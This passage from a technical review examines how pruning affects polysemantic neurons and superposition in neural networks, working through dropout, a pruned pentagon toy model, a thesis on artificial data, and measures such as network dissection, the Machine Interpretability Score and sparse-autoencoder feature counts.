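Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, develop this idea for deep networks. They use dropout as their source of noise, a training technique that switches off a random share D of the neurons in a layer. If a code has no redundancy, each layer with dropout destroys a share D of the information that reaches it. After N such layers, a network that could originally transmit an amount C transmits

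C(1 − D)ᴺ

With an error-correcting code, each layer can restore what the previous one lost, so the network can transmit C(1 − D) at any depth. With 20 percent dropout in each of ten layers, that is 80 percent of the original capacity, compared with 11 percent under the first formula.

To test whether training finds such codes, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to pass its input through many layers with dropout. They estimated how much information each layer shared with the input and found that this amount didn't decay exponentially with depth. They then varied the dropout rate in an image autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs pictures, using an 18-layer ResNet as the encoder.

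In a redundant layer of the autoencoder, a few directions account for most of the variation in activity. Measurements of each layer showed that higher dropout generally strengthened this pattern. Without dropout, the early and late layers were more redundant than the middle ones.

These results are good evidence that noise makes layers redundant, but weaker evidence that it makes neurons polysemantic, because Marshall and Kirchner didn't count the features each neuron responds to. A layer with several identical copies of neurons that each respond to one feature would also concentrate its variation in a few directions.

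The noise account also conflicts with the crowding account. Superposition uses up a layer's spare room, but redundancy requires some, so a highly mixed layer could be very full or have space left over.

### Combinations that the task needs

Sometimes a neuron responds to two features because the task depends on both. Suppose s and c are each either 0 or 1, and the network must output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No threshold on a weighted sum of s and c gives the right answer, but two neurons are enough:

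h₁ = ReLU(s + c)

h₂ = ReLU(s + c − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

With one feature on, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. With both on, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 0. Both neurons respond to both features, but the layer doesn't store s and c in superposition, because either feature alone produces the same pair of values and no decoder can recover which one was on.

In this case, making a neuron cleaner damages the network. If pruning removes the connection from c to h₁, that neuron responds only to s, and the network can no longer do the task. Retraining the remaining weights doesn't help. The output has to rise with c when s is 0 and fall with c when s is 1, but h₂ is now the only neuron that receives c, and it can only move the output in one direction as c grows.

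Neuroscientists have proposed a similar benefit for mixed neurons in the brain. Rigotti and colleagues showed in 2013 that nonlinear mixing lets the activity of a population of neurons vary along more dimensions, which makes that activity easier for a linear readout to classify. But Shi and colleagues describe a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma in which mixing reduced how accurately the separate stimuli could be recovered.

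A network might also represent some properties as curves instead of single directions. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues (2025) found days, months and years arranged in circles in language models, each circle in a two-dimensional plane. If two neurons carry the circle for the days of the week, each will respond to several days. This looks like superposition if we count the days as seven features sharing two dimensions, but there is no crowding if we count "position in the week" as one property that uses both dimensions.

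When Engels and colleagues altered the activity in these planes, the models' answers changed on two tasks, so the circles affect behaviour. Researchers still disagree about what the circles are, because separate features that tend to occur together could also form a circle when a layer compresses them. Black and colleagues found related evidence in the image classifier InceptionV1, where scaling one layer's activations changed their meaning later in the network. That shouldn't happen if a feature's identity depends only on its direction.

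### Evidence from trained networks

Looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly doesn't show which of these causes is responsible. Shi and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who compared trained neurons with random directions in activation space and found coherent patterns in the most strongly activating inputs about equally often for both.

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found more direct evidence in the Pythia language models. In the early layers, single neurons responded both to a particular compound word and to unrelated sequences of words. For one compound, adding up the activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations they observed. We would expect this if features are spread over several neurons, and they interpret it as superposition. They didn't try to show that the layer holds more features than neurons, and the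 neurons might instead respond to combinations of finer features.

In another review, Bereska and Gavves (2024) treat rotation, redundancy caused by training noise, and crowding as competing explanations, and adopt crowding as a working hypothesis. That seems reasonable, because crowding readily produces mixed neurons in toy models. But no one has measured how much each cause contributes in trained networks, so a change in mixing after pruning can't simply be credited to superposition.

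### Pruning the pentagon

Even when superposition is certainly the cause, the two can change separately. The pentagon from the toy model shows this with a few multiplications. This example is a hand calculation and not a published result. The weights of the two neurons for the five features are

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
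| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.951 | 0.588 | −0.588 | −0.951 |

Neuron 1 responds to five features and neuron 2 to four, an average of 4.5. Magnitude pruning would first delete the two smallest nonzero weights, which are both 0.309. Neuron 1 would then respond to three features and the average would fall to 3.5, so the layer would look noticeably less mixed when judged by its neurons.

However, all five features still share two dimensions, each with a distinct direction, and the average dimensionality per feature is still 0.40. Feature 1 is now at right angles to features 2 and 5, with which it used to overlap by 0.309, but the overlaps between features 2 and 3 and between features 4 and 5 have each risen from 0.309 to 0.559.

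This makes the readout worse, even when only one feature is active. With the original bias of −0.309, feature 2 alone now produces a reading of 0.595 for itself and a false reading of 0.25 for feature 3. Features 3, 4 and 5 cause similar errors, so four of the five single-feature inputs are misread.

Retraining can reduce the damage but not undo it. Features 2 and 5 now lie on the axis of neuron 2 and must point in opposite directions to remain distinct. The other three features must fit into the two half-planes on either side, so at least one side holds two of them. Some neighbouring directions are then at most 60 degrees apart, instead of 72, so the largest overlap between directions of length 1 is at least 0.5.

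If pruning then deletes the two weights of 0.588, the average falls again, to 2.5 features per neuron. But features 3 and 4 now have identical weights, so the network can no longer distinguish them. The neuron count drops by one at each of the two steps, but only the second step reduces the number of features the layer can distinguish.

The neuron count also depends on which weights are treated as responses. If a researcher ignores weights below 0.35, the average is 3.5 both for the original pentagon and after the first step.

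Removing a whole neuron has a different effect. If only neuron 1 remains, the layer has one dimension with two possible directions, so it can hold at most two features that the network can tell apart. If retraining keeps one feature in each direction and drops the other three, the average falls from 4.5 features per neuron to 2, even though the layer has lost half its dimensions.

### What each cause predicts

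These examples lead to different predictions for the two kinds of pruning. The table assumes some retraining after the cut.

| Cause of mixing | Removing individual weights | Removing whole neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superposition | Fewer features per neuron, but the features still overlap unless some disappear | More overlap, or loss of the less important features |
| Rotation | Neurons can become clean with no loss of accuracy | Little change until the spare dimensions run out |
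| Collision at the start | Some features can move to unused neurons | Little change in the neurons that remain |
| Redundancy | Fewer features per neuron, with little loss of accuracy | Accuracy holds until the spare capacity runs out |
| Useful combination | Neurons become clean only if the task suffers | The network loses the function or rebuilds it with other mixed neurons |

Rotation gives the most favourable prediction for weight pruning. Deleting the weight from B to n₁ in the rotated pair leaves n₁ with A alone, while n₂ still mixes both features. The average falls from 2 features per neuron to 1.5, but A and B, which were at right angles, now overlap by 0.5. Deleting the weight from A to n₂ as well leaves n₂ with B alone, so the layer keeps all its information with half its weights.

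Removing neurons from a rotated layer does much less. If ten features are spread across 1,000 neurons in arbitrary directions, removing half the neurons leaves 500 dimensions for the ten features, but each remaining neuron still responds to all ten.

In the example of random collisions, about 95 of the 1,000 neurons carry at least one feature. If pruning removes only the unused neurons, the average number of features per neuron rises from 0.1 to about 1.05, even though no surviving neuron has changed. Pruning a redundant layer can also shift the average without changing any surviving neuron, and the shift can go either way. If four neurons carry A, B, A + B and A − B, removing A + B and A − B leaves only clean neurons, while removing A and B leaves only mixed ones. The layer still holds both features in either case. A method that removes the neurons with the smallest incoming weights would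 remove the clean ones first.

A drop in the number of features per neuron after weight pruning is consistent with almost every cause in the table, because a neuron with fewer inputs tends to respond to fewer things. To narrow down the cause, a study would also need to track accuracy and how many features the network still represents. If neurons become less mixed without a drop in either, the mixing was probably unnecessary.

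Retraining the pruned network could also help distinguish between causes. If the starting weights determine which features share a neuron, the lottery ticket procedure should often reproduce the same mixtures, because it resets the surviving weights to their early values. A new random start for the same pruned network should produce different mixtures. If crowding is responsible, the mixtures should depend more on which features rarely occur together, and should survive a new start better.

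### A test with known features

In the bachelor's thesis *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, Plettscher tested neuron removal on artificial data with known features. Plettscher expected mixing to increase, assuming that fewer neurons would have to represent the same features.

Each of the six experiments used a randomly weighted network to define the problem. The values of its hidden neurons were the features, and its two outputs were the correct answers. A second network compressed the features into 5 or 10 numbers, and a third, the network under study, was trained to predict the answers from those numbers. Plettscher then removed the third network's hidden neurons with the smallest average incoming weights and retrained what was left.

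The thesis defines a neuron as representing a feature if the feature changes the neuron's activation by more than some threshold. Because a suitable threshold is hard to choose, the experiments instead used the score

P = Σᵢ |gᵢ| / maxᵢ |gᵢ|

where gᵢ is the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to feature i, meaning how fast the activation changes as that feature changes. A neuron that responds equally to two features and to nothing else scores 2. So does a neuron with one gradient of 1 and ten of 0.1, although many people would call that neuron nearly monosemantic.

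In the four experiments with ReLU neurons, the gradient depends on the input, so Plettscher averaged it while raising one feature from 0 to 1 with all the others absent. This method misses neurons that respond only to combinations of features. The neuron h₂ in the earlier example would score 0, because neither feature activates it alone.

Plettscher ran every experiment with and without dropout. The results below are for the highest pruning levels. Where the thesis gives a figure, these levels removed around 70 percent or more of the parameters.

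| Experiment | Features | Hidden neurons | Change in score without dropout | Change in score with dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear 1 | 32 | 160 | No significant change | Small fall, no clear trend |
| Linear 2 | 64 | 384 | Rise of over 5%, with large fluctuations | Slight fall |
| ReLU 1 | 16 | 96 | No significant change | No significant change |
| ReLU 2 | 32 | 160 | Fall of about 5% | Fall of about 11% |
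| ReLU 3 | 64 | 384 | Fall | No clear trend |
| ReLU 4 | 128 | 768 | Fall | Fall |

Plettscher concluded that pruning had no definite effect on mixing, though mixing tended to decrease in some cases. The thesis gives two possible reasons for the decrease. Pruning may remove neurons whose features matter little, so the remaining neurons don't have to take those features over. It may also reduce overfitting, so that the network represents mainly the most relevant features. Both explanations allow for the network losing features. The pentagon can likewise end up with fewer features per neuron after losing a neuron, if it also loses features.

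The evidence for a decrease in the score is weak. In the second linear experiment, the score fell by about 7 percent between pruning levels of 16 and 18 percent, more than the overall change from pruning 70 percent. Ordinary training also changed the score in the third ReLU experiment, raising it by about 6 percent without dropout and lowering it by around 19 percent with dropout. Plettscher mentions no finetuned control and no repeated runs from different starting weights, so the changes could come from retraining or chance.

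The set-up also makes it hard to connect the scores with crowding. Across the experiments, the intended average number of features present at once ranged from 4.8 to 12.8, but the networks received only 5 or 10 inputs, so the features were heavily mixed before they reached the first neuron. In the linear experiments, every hidden layer is a linear function of ten numbers, so even a layer of 256 neurons uses at most ten dimensions. Removing half of those neurons needn't reduce that number. Each network also had to produce only two outputs, so keeping the features separate had little benefit.

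Plettscher measured how well each network covered the features by adding up each feature's share of the gradients across all neurons and capping the total at 1. The starting networks scored between 0.95 and 0.99. But a network can get a perfect score without distinguishing any of the features. If 160 neurons all responded equally to all 32 features, each feature's shares would add up to 5, which the measure would cap at 1.

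The dropout results don't clearly support the noise account either. If dropout encourages redundant, mixed codes, it should tend to raise the score, but in the third ReLU experiment the score fell during training with dropout and rose without it. A single run can't rule out the account, and the score doesn't measure redundancy directly. Plettscher left tests on real images, such as the handwritten digits in MNIST, to future work. Real images don't come with known features to check against, so researchers need another way to measure how mixed a neuron is.

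## How the mixing of meanings is measured

To measure mixing in networks trained on real images, researchers use human labels for the images, similarity ratings from a second network, or a list of features that a second network learns from a layer's activations. Most of these measures score one neuron at a time, so they at best give evidence about polysemanticity. Only the learned list lets researchers compare the number of features with the number of neurons.

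### Labelled concepts

Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, checks whether a unit is active in the same parts of an image where people have marked some concept. It relies on Broden, a collection of images with pixel-by-pixel labels for colours, textures, objects, scenes and other concepts. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, describe the steps:

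1. Record the unit's activation at every position of every Broden image, and find the threshold that it exceeds at 0.5 percent of these positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, compare the marked pixels M with the pixels L that carry the concept's label, using a ratio called intersection over union:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

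The ratio is 1 when the two regions coincide and 0 when they share no pixels. A unit counts as interpretable if the ratio exceeds 0.05, and it is named after the concept with the highest ratio. Frankle and Bau report the number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts they detect.

A unit can pass as interpretable even if it has a second meaning. In a dataset with 10,000 pixels labelled "cat" and 20,000 labelled "car", a unit's activation might exceed the threshold on 5,000 pixels, half on cats and half on cars. The ratio is then 2,500/12,500 = 0.20 for cats and 2,500/22,500 = 0.11 for cars. Both values are above the cutoff, but the unit is recorded only as an interpretable cat unit. Counting every concept above the cutoff would detect the second meaning, but it would also make some units with one meaning appear to have several, because Broden's concepts form a hierarchy.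 For example, a wheel detector might pass for both "wheel" and "car".

The fixed threshold also limits which concepts a unit can match. In a fully labelled set, the marked region covers 0.5 percent of the pixels, so the ratio can't exceed 0.05 for a concept that covers more than 10 percent of them or less than 0.025 percent. A perfect sky detector could therefore fail if sky covers more than 10 percent of the pixels. A unit also fails if it responds to a single thing that has no Broden label. Whether a unit passes or fails therefore doesn't show whether it is monosemantic or polysemantic.

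### How alike the top images look

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) does not need labels. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) bases it on an earlier experiment with people. A participant looks at nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant then sees two new images, called queries, and picks the one that should activate the unit more. Someone with no idea what the unit detects will be right half the time on average.

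Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participant with DreamSim, a model trained to match people's ratings of how similar two images are. Let s(q, E⁺) be the average similarity of query q to the strongly activating images, and s(q, E⁻) its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The probability of a correct choice between the queries q⁺ and q⁻ is

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

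where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The MIS is the average of p over 20 such tasks. The only free parameter is α, which Zimmermann and colleagues fitted to 5 percent of the units with human scores. They give its value as 0.16. Multiplying differences between cosine similarities by 0.16 could never produce a p above 0.66, yet their scores reach 0.99, so the calculation presumably divides by 0.16.

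Zimmermann and colleagues checked the MIS against human data from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which released more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units from nine models. Across units, the MIS and the human scores had a correlation of 0.80. Each unit had only about 30 participants, which gives a rough estimate of its interpretability, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that the highest correlation achievable with such noisy data was 0.82. For averages over whole models, the correlation was 0.98.

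They also used the MIS to make predictions before collecting any answers. From the untested units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each network, and showed them to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

This is strong evidence that the MIS predicts how well people do at the task. But people can also do well on a unit with two meanings, because someone who has seen cats and cars can easily pick another cat. Suppose the strongly activating query for a clean cat unit is a cat whose average similarity is 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while the other query's similarities are 0.35 and 0.45. Dividing by 0.16 as above gives p = σ(0.4/0.16) = 0.92. If half of the strongly activating cats are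 replaced with cars, to which the cat query has a similarity of 0.3, its average falls to 0.45 and p to 0.83. This is still far above the averages of 0.59 and 0.63 for the hardest units in the two networks.

A unit with one meaning can also score badly. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) found consistently low MIS values in GoogLeNet's final layer, where each unit stands for one class. (They call the MIS the Mechanistic Interpretability Score.) In the three networks they checked, a unit's score had almost no correlation with how accurately the network recognised its class. Differences between photographs of the same class may partly explain the low scores. For example, the grocery-store neuron responds to both produce and storefronts.

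Simple features raise the MIS. Zimmermann and colleagues found that an untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance and noticed that its units depended heavily on colour. During training, the average MIS rose to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then declined over the remaining 99 while accuracy improved. They suggest that training first produces detectors for colours and simple shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. Von Rad and Seuffert also found high scores in networks with an accuracy of 0.1 percent, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. A change in the MIS after pruning could therefore reflect a change in how complex the features are, rather than in how many meanings each unit has.

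The MIS also does not match the trend that Elhage and colleagues reported for GoogLeNet, where the share of mixed neurons rises with depth. Across 835 models, the average MIS falls over the first fifth of the layers, then rises steadily until the last tenth. GoogLeNet may be unusual, but it seems at least as likely that the MIS and Elhage's observation concern different things.

Any score of this kind also depends on the network that supplies the similarities. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) tested a score that averages the similarity between the images that activate a unit, using three image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a vector). The average cosine similarity between pairs of pictures was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3, and the scores were likewise highest with CLIP and lowest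 with DINOv3. The MIS is less affected because it uses differences between similarities, which stay the same when every similarity rises by the same amount.

### Spread over classes

ImageNet's class labels allow a cheaper measure. Take the images that activate a unit most strongly, perhaps the top 100, and let p꜀ be the share that belongs to class c. The label entropy is

H = −Σ꜀ p꜀ ln p꜀

The entropy H is zero if all the images belong to one class. For a unit whose images are split evenly over four classes, H is ln 4 = 1.39 nats (entropy measured with natural logarithms). The exponential exp(H) converts the entropy into an effective number of classes, here 4. If the shares are 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the entropy is 0.94 nats and the effective number is 2.6, because rare classes add little.

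Label entropy measures how widely a unit's top images are spread over classes, so it can make a unit with one meaning look much more mixed than a unit with two. A floppy-ear unit whose top images spread evenly over 20 dog breeds has an entropy of ln 20 = 3.00, while a unit for cats and cars whose top images spread evenly over two cat classes and two car classes has an entropy of only ln 4 = 1.39. Edge detectors in early layers also have high entropy, since edges occur in every class. Comparing a unit with itself before and after pruning is therefore safer than comparing it with units in other layers, though a dog unit that stops distinguishing breeds will still appear to have gained meanings. The number of images also limits the entropy. 100 images can't give an entropy above ln 100 = 4.61, whereas 1,000 classes would allow 6.91.

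Discriminability measures how well a unit's activation separates one class from the rest. Researchers define it in several ways, commonly as the AUROC, which is the probability that a random image from the class activates the unit more than a random image from outside it, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5. The AUROC includes weak activations, which label entropy leaves out, but a second meaning hardly affects it when there are many classes. If a unit responds equally to tabby cats and to nine classes of car, and to nothing else, a tabby image activates it more than images from 990 of the other 999 classes and ties with images from the remaining nine, so the AUROC is 0.995.

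Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare all classes at once, though in language models. For each of k concepts, they estimate the distribution of a neuron's activation. They then compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the separate ones. The neuron's score is

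√(JSD / log₂ k)

which is 0 if all the distributions are identical and 1 if no two overlap.

A neuron can score high without having a single meaning, because the score measures how well its activations separate the concepts. With four concepts, a neuron whose activation is always 1 for the first and 0.1 for the others scores 0.64. A neuron with an activation of 1 for two concepts and 0.1 for the other two scores 0.71, and a neuron with a different level for each concept scores 1. Fereidouni and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving a score of 1 to any neuron that is active for only one concept.

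They also report a simpler measure of overlap. For each concept, they list the 80 neurons with the highest average activation, then calculate the share of listed neurons that appear on every list. For four parts of speech in the language model Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was about 38 percent. Some of those shared neurons may be active on nearly all text, which would put them on every list even if they had no particular meaning.

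### Groups among the top images

A more direct way to count a unit's meanings is to sort its top images into groups. An encoder turns each image into a vector, a clustering algorithm groups vectors that lie close together, and the number of groups serves as the number of meanings.

This number depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Some algorithms return as many groups as the researcher requests, and others need a cutoff for how close two images must be to share a group. GoogLeNet's unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. A strict cutoff would sort these images into three groups, and a loose one would sort them into two. The grocery-store neuron would probably get two groups for a single meaning. The choice of encoder also matters, for the reason Filus and Pokuciński found.

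Researchers can also miss a meaning if they look at too few images. If a second meaning accounts for a tenth of the images that activate a unit, a random sample of nine misses it 39 percent of the time, and a sample of 50 about 0.5 percent of the time. But the top images aren't a random sample. If the second meaning always activates the unit more weakly than the first, it may not appear even among the top thousand. Label entropy and the MIS have the same weakness, and so does network dissection with its 0.5 percent threshold.

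### Directions that are not neurons

A score for single neurons can't show whether the same layer has cleaner directions that don't line up with neurons. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, searched for such directions in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They took an early layer with 256 channels, averaged each channel over the image, and grouped the images by their activations using k-means. They used the centre of each group as a direction. They then scored each neuron and each direction by the average similarity of the five images that activated it most.

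The directions scored higher than the neurons, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 of them. They also did better in an automated version of the two-image task, with the largest gain when similarity was judged by colour. Klindt and colleagues also added the activations of every pair of neurons. Most sums scored lower than the better neuron of the pair, but a good fraction scored higher.

These results are consistent with superposition, as Klindt and colleagues say, but rotation alone could also produce them. In the rotated pair from the previous section, adding the two mixed neurons isolates A. Finding 256 good directions in a layer with 256 channels doesn't show that the layer holds more features than dimensions, and neither does finding 512 unless each can be read separately.

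The comparison may also favour the directions. K-means groups pictures that produce similar activations, so the top pictures for a group's direction are likely to resemble one another. Klindt and colleagues found a gap between neurons and directions in untrained networks as well. Training can't have caused that gap, so some of the difference in trained networks probably comes from the pictures and the method.

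### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for counting features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list. For a layer with N neurons and a list of D entries, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec z

and training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

Here x is the layer's activation, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry. The first term keeps the reconstruction x′ close to x, and the second, weighted by λ, pushes most entries to zero. D is usually several times N, so the list can hold more features than the layer has neurons.

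Counting every entry that is ever active would give one that fires once in a million images the same weight as one that fires constantly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weight the entries by use instead. They add up each entry's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives shares pᵢ. The number of effective features and the degree of superposition are then

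F = exp(H(p)) = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

ψ = F/N

This is the same calculation as the effective number of classes. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to represent its features without interference, so a ψ above 1 indicates superposition.

For the pentagon, with five equally used features in two neurons, F is 5 and ψ is 2.5. If one feature accounts for 60 percent of the total activation and the other four for 10 percent each, F drops to 3.4 and ψ to 1.7, although the layer still stores five features. The difference can be large in a real network. In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 entries were active at some point, but Bereska and colleagues put F at 5,600. (They also give a figure of about 10,000 for what appears to be the same layer.)

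Rotation doesn't affect this measure, which is a great advantage. An SAE that finds features A and B in the rotated pair gives F = 2 and ψ = 1 if both are used equally, however mixed the two neurons look. The measure's main weakness is that it can mislead when a layer uses only some of its dimensions. In Plettscher's linear experiments, a hidden layer of 256 neurons varied along at most ten dimensions. If such a layer stored 32 equally used features, ψ would be 32/256 = 0.125, so the layer would appear to have plenty of room even though the features would have to share ten dimensions.

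F also doesn't measure how accurately each feature can be read. Shi and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the packing degree. It is the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can recover to a chosen accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. For two rare features stored in one dimension, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder, but 0 with a linear decoder that must recover more than half the variance. Like feature dimensionality, it can be calculated only if the feature directions are known.

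### Tests of the count

Bereska and colleagues tested their measure on 100 toy models that represented 20 features in five neurons, at levels of feature sparsity from 0.1 to 99.9 percent. They trained an SAE with 40 entries on each model and compared the result with the value from applying the same entropy formula to the toy model's own weights. The correlation was 0.94. An alternative based on the size of the SAE's weights failed, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 where the reference values ran from 1 to 4. The correlation is good evidence that the SAE preserves the ordering of the models, but weaker evidence that F is the right number, because the reference values came from the same formula.

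When Bereska and colleagues narrowed small transformers that reversed or sorted sequences, ψ rose towards 1. Narrowing the transformers further made them fail instead of raising ψ above 1. That fits the theory, since sequence tasks use the same features on nearly every input.

Dropout illustrates why the two ideas should be kept separate. If dropout spreads each feature over more neurons, as Marshall and Kirchner proposed, each neuron should mix more features. But in small networks, dropout reduced F by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the redundant copies use up room, so the network keeps fewer features. They didn't measure how mixed the individual neurons were, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

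They also applied the measure to image classifiers trained to resist small, harmful changes to the input. On simple datasets of digits and clothing, F grew to as much as twice its original value with two classes and fell by up to 60 percent with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their effective features, while later ones gained up to four times as many. For convolutional layers, they treated each position in the image as a separate sample and counted features across channels. This procedure would also work on ImageNet networks.

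### How the autoencoder affects the count

F can never exceed D, the number of entries in the list, so a short list limits ψ. If D is half of N, ψ is at most 0.5 whatever the layer contains. A long list can inflate F through feature splitting, in which several entries divide one feature between them. If each of the pentagon's five features splits into two equally used halves, F doubles to 10 and ψ to 5, even though the layer is unchanged.

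The penalty λ can limit splitting. Bereska and colleagues varied the length of the list from half to 16 times the width of a 64-neuron layer. At λ = 0.01, F kept growing as the list got longer. At λ = 0.1 and above, F levelled off, but at λ = 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely.

The right penalty λ depends on the size of the activations, which pruning can change. Suppose a feature has a fixed direction of length 1 and a strength of a, which the SAE estimates as z. The loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so with λ = 0.1 the SAE sets any feature weaker than 0.05 to zero. If pruning halves every activation, features that had strengths between 0.05 and 0.1 also drop out of the count, even though the network still represents them. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling the activations of both networks to the same average size before training the SAEs.

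An imperfect SAE can make F too low or too high. F leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so a poor fit can make a layer seem to have fewer features than it does. An SAE can also contain entries that play no part in the network's computation, which raises F. Even a good fit doesn't prove that the entries are real features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

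Two SAEs trained on the same layer from different starting values can give different counts. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical SAE settings and not treating F as a literal number of features. For a pruning study, that means training new SAEs from several starting values on each of the dense network, the pruned network and the finetuned control, and reporting the reconstruction error next to F. If pruning makes the activations harder to reconstruct, a fall in F may be due more to the SAE than to a change in superposition.

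| Measure | What it counts | Detects polysemanticity? | Detects superposition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network dissection | Units whose active region matches a labelled concept | No, a unit with two meanings can pass | No |
| Machine Interpretability Score | How predictable a unit's strongest activations are from example images | Partly; mixing lowers it, but so do varied images of one thing | No |
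| Label entropy | Effective number of classes among a unit's top images | Partly; it treats related classes as separate meanings | No |
| Discriminability (AUROC) | How well a unit separates one class from the rest | Poorly when there are many classes | No |
| Jensen–Shannon separability | How far apart a unit's activations are for different concepts | Partly; a unit with two meanings can outscore a clean one | No |
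| Clusters of top images | Groups of similar images that activate a unit | Yes, if the groups match meanings and the weaker meanings appear | No |
| Similarity scores for other directions (Klindt and colleagues) | How alike the top images are for directions and for neurons | Indirectly, by finding cleaner directions | No, rotation gives the same result |
| Effective features F and ratio ψ | SAE entries weighted by use, and their number per neuron | No, it ignores which neurons carry a feature | Yes, if the SAE finds the real features and the layer uses all its dimensions |

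## Pruned convolutional networks on ImageNet

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of superposition, or a count of each neuron's meanings, in an ImageNet network before and after pruning. Searches of preprint archives, PubMed and the web found neither. The tools for such a study are recent. In December 2025, Bereska and colleagues still described the measurement of superposition as unexplored.

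Some studies come close to measuring superposition before and after pruning in a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Plettscher scores mixing before and after pruning, but on artificial data. Anand, Foster and Pandiarajan, in *Subnetworks and Superposition*, prune AlexNet until a mixed neuron responds mainly to one of its meanings, but they don't measure superposition in the network before and after. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, compares the sparse-autoencoder features of dense and pruned networks, but uses vision transformers.

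The available studies of convolutional networks measure the interpretability of units, extracted concepts or explanations of single predictions. Any of these measures could change without a change in superposition, and vice versa.

### Recognisable units in ResNet-50

Frankle and Bau started from three hypotheses. Pruning might not affect interpretability until accuracy falls. It might improve interpretability by removing surplus weights that obscure a simpler function. Or it might reduce interpretability, because a network with fewer weights has to compress its concepts in ways that obscure them. The third hypothesis resembles crowding, except that Frankle and Bau removed individual weights, so every layer kept all its units.

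The researchers pruned three ResNet-50 networks, each from a different random start, in rounds of 20 percent, using the lottery ticket procedure with resets to an early point in training. The paper says the weights with the highest magnitudes were deleted, but this must be a slip for the lowest. The earlier methods it cites delete the smallest weights, and a network would hardly keep its accuracy after losing the largest 83 percent of its weights.

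At each level they applied network dissection to 2,048 units in the last group of layers, where they expected to find units that detect objects and scenes. Accuracy matched the dense network's until 16.8 percent of the weights remained, after eight rounds of pruning (0.8⁸). With about 10 percent left, accuracy was a percentage point lower, and further pruning reduced it faster. In all three runs, the number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts they detected also held steady down to 16.8 percent, then gradually declined. The abstract says both counts hold steady until more than 90 percent of the weights are gone, but the results support a limit closer to 83 percent, with a small loss after that.

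Frankle and Bau conclude that the first hypothesis is right, and that weights a network doesn't need for accuracy aren't needed for interpretability either. Extra training is less of a concern here than in studies that finetune, because each pruned network repeated most of the original training instead of adding to it.

However, the count of interpretable units could stay the same even if mixing changed a lot. The unit for cats and cars in the earlier example counted as a cat unit because its ratio of 0.20 was above the cutoff of 0.05. If pruning removed its response to cars and all 5,000 of its active pixels fell on cats, the ratio would rise to 0.50, but it would still count as one interpretable unit. Pruning could therefore remove the second meaning from every unit of this kind, or add one to every clean unit, without changing either of the reported totals.

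The count is more sensitive to changes in units with many meanings. If a unit's 5,000 pixels were spread evenly over ten concepts with 10,000 labelled pixels each, its ratio for each would be 500/14,500 = 0.03, and it would fail. With five concepts, the ratio would be 1,000/14,000 = 0.07, and it would pass. So if pruning had turned many heavily mixed units into moderately mixed ones, the number of interpretable units should have gone up. It didn't, which is some evidence against a large reduction in mixing. This isn't conclusive, because the remaining meanings might have no Broden label, or other units might have become less interpretable at the same time.

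None of this gives the number of features in the layer, so Frankle and Bau's result is compatible with more superposition, less, or no change. For example, if the 2,048 units represented 3,000 features before pruning and 2,500 afterwards, the ratio of features to units would fall from 1.46 to 1.22, but the count of interpretable units could stay the same. The count could also stay the same if the number of features rose from 3,000 to 3,500.

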